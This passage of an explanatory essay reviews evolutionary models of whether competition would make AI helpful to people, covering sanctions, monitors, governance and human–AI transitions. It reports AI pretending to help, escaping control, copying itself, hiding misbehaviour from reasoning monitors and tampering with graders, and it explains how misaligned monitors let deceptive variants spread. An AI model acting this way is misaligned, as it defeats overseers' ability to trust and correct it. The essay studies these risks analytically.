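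More reassuringly, AI in the model can't drive people to extinction if it can't repair itself at all and its effect on people has a limit. As the human population falls, fewer people are available to restore failed systems, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The smaller AI population then does less harm, and people can recover. Predators that eat only one kind of prey face a similar limit, because they begin to starve as the prey becomes scarce.

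The human population could still fall disastrously first, and Lo and Zhao don't prove that it would return to its old size. The protection also works only if AI loses support as people disappear. Cotra thinks a few thousand helpers might eventually be enough for an AI, and in that case almost everyone could die before its repairs were affected.

If AI can repair itself well enough to keep growing, the outcome may depend on luck. In one set of simulations, AI had to help 32 per cent of the time for people to be safe, and it started below that. A growing human population could restore more systems, which increased the reward for helping, but the AI population was growing too. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI down, and people reached safety three generations later. In another, with only one early failure, people declined towards extinction. People reached safety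 within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures struck.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

At present people can refuse to run unhelpful systems as well as restore helpful ones. Mohseni works out how strong such a sanction has to be if variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave people 25 per cent of the resources, while misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 60 per cent of misaligned variants and take half of what they have, misaligned variants keep 70 per cent on average, compared with 75 per cent for aligned ones, and die out. If monitors catch only 40 per cent, misaligned variants keep 80 per cent and take over.

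In general, misaligned variants spread when the expected sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants give to people. Lo and Zhao reach the same condition for the case where people never misjudge a system. Helping then spreads if the penalty for not helping is greater than what a system gives up by helping.

Mohseni's result becomes more worrying if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population and misaligned monitors catch nobody. In the example, misaligned variants still die out if they start as less than a sixth of the population. Above that, there are too few honest monitors, and misaligned variants take over. He therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

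One very caring AI wouldn't solve the problem either. If several AIs care about people, each would prefer that another spend the resources to look after them. The most caring AI spends first, so it keeps less and grows more slowly than the others. In Mohseni's model, if even one AI with resources isn't aligned enough, people eventually end up no better off than before AI.

Lo and Zhao find that punishing unhelpful systems as heavily as possible can backfire, even though the results above suggest that people should do it. Suppose helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. Suppose also that evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the systems that neither pretend nor escape. The table shows how fast each kind of AI grows, where 1 is its growth without these reductions or any penalties.

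| Growth lost by an AI that people judge unhelpful | Neither helps nor pretends | Helps | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

A severe penalty favours pretending to help, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake, while the pretenders in this model never are. Competition favours genuine help only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, even the maximum penalty would favour genuine help, so reducing mistakes may help more than increasing the penalty.

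Boudry and Friederich are right that breeders can produce docile animals, but breeders can select only for traits they can detect. People who weed rice fields by hand, for example, pull up the barnyard grass they recognise, and have accidentally bred some that looks so much like rice that they miss it.

### Which assumptions have researchers tested?

Simple versions of copying and variation already exist. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues gave two open language models software that let them act on a computer. One model started separate working copies of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and the other did so in 90 per cent. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own code, and the share of problems it solved on a standard programming test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The researchers set the copying task and chose the programming test, so both experiments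 were closer to breeding than to an open ecosystem.

There is also evidence that penalties can teach AI to hide bad behaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These cases support the worry about AI pretending, but neither shows that deceptive families of AI outcompete honest ones over many generations.

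Nobody has tested whether restoration after disasters makes AI more helpful. Many agents could fail at once, since one company can run thousands that depend on the same model. But Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that destroyed every copy people didn't restore, so they guessed how often this happens. When a chatbot fails today, its company normally restores the whole service without checking which copies had helped people.

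The model also assumes that copies in the same family decide independently whether to help, which is doubtful if they run the same AI model and can message each other. If they all do the same thing, a family can't protect itself by having a fifth of its copies help. In the worked case without self-repair, competition then favours either always helping or never helping, and it favours always helping only if people are more than 99.4 per cent accurate. With independent copies, accuracy above 85.5 per cent was enough for competition to favour some help.

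Mohseni's assumption that variants spread by keeping more resources is also untested. At present a model doesn't get more chips by leaving people with less, because developers and customers decide which models to run. The assumption would become more realistic if AIs owned property and paid for their own computing. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would allow AIs to own property.

Even if both models are right about the direction of change, the change could be slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of AI after developers stop controlling it, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to the favoured amount of help. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is at least 300 years. Helpfulness can disappear faster if people restore systems at random. If helping reduces growth by 5 per cent, then after 50 generations an always-helpful family shrinks to about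 8 per cent of its original size relative to a selfish one. Over the next few decades, developers' decisions may well matter more than either process.

### Can governance keep the relationship stable?

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) is more optimistic. He proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which AI provides services such as prediction and physical assistance while people provide energy, maintenance and legal permission. He takes from biology the idea that partnerships last when both sides gain, neither can push all the burdens onto the other, and each can punish the other or leave, though he doesn't think AI is literally another species.

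His mathematical model includes physical safety, psychological trust and social acceptance, because an AI that never injures anyone could still manipulate people or make them dependent on it. In his simulations, well-governed mutualism leads to stable coexistence with almost no domination. Too little governance can let one side dominate, and too much can prevent useful development. Lo and Zhao also find that control can be too strong, but for a different reason, which is that it rewards pretending.

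The simulations are weak evidence that governance would work in practice. Chakraborty builds governance into the equations as a stabilising force, so we should expect it to stabilise the simulated relationship. He also treats people and AI as two interacting groups and doesn't examine whether selfish AI families would outcompete helpful ones, or whether people would keep paying for the governance. His work is more useful for identifying what a good relationship would need than for predicting that we will get one.

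### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Competition between humans and AI would matter much less if they reproduced as a single unit. Something like this has happened several times in the history of life, as when separate cells evolved into animals whose cells now mostly succeed or fail together. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition in individuality. In 2025 Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could go through one. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers cases in which one part of the new individual begins as a product or tool of the other, as AI did.

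Müller and colleagues also warn of a major transition, but they fear a different outcome. Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of such transitions, says in the press release that evolving AI could replace or at least dominate people.

It isn't obvious how people and AI could start reproducing together. One way would be to give each child an AI that could copy itself only for that child's own children. Families whose AI served them badly might then have fewer descendants, so that AI would be copied less. But a company could sell a better AI to everyone the following year, and an AI's spread would then no longer depend on how many descendants its family had.

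Organisations may be a more plausible unit than families. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt thinks it is still unclear how people and self-copying AI could undergo a transition, and looks to organisations that combine the two and replicate as a possible route. A restaurant chain does something similar when it opens a new branch with the same recipes, software and staff rules. If branches where people and AI worked well together were copied more often, competition would favour that teamwork.

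Competition wouldn't necessarily favour the people, though. A restaurant branch that replaced its cooks with robots might lead to even more branches. Even if people remained essential, what is good for the whole can be bad for its parts, as when skin cells constantly die to protect the body.
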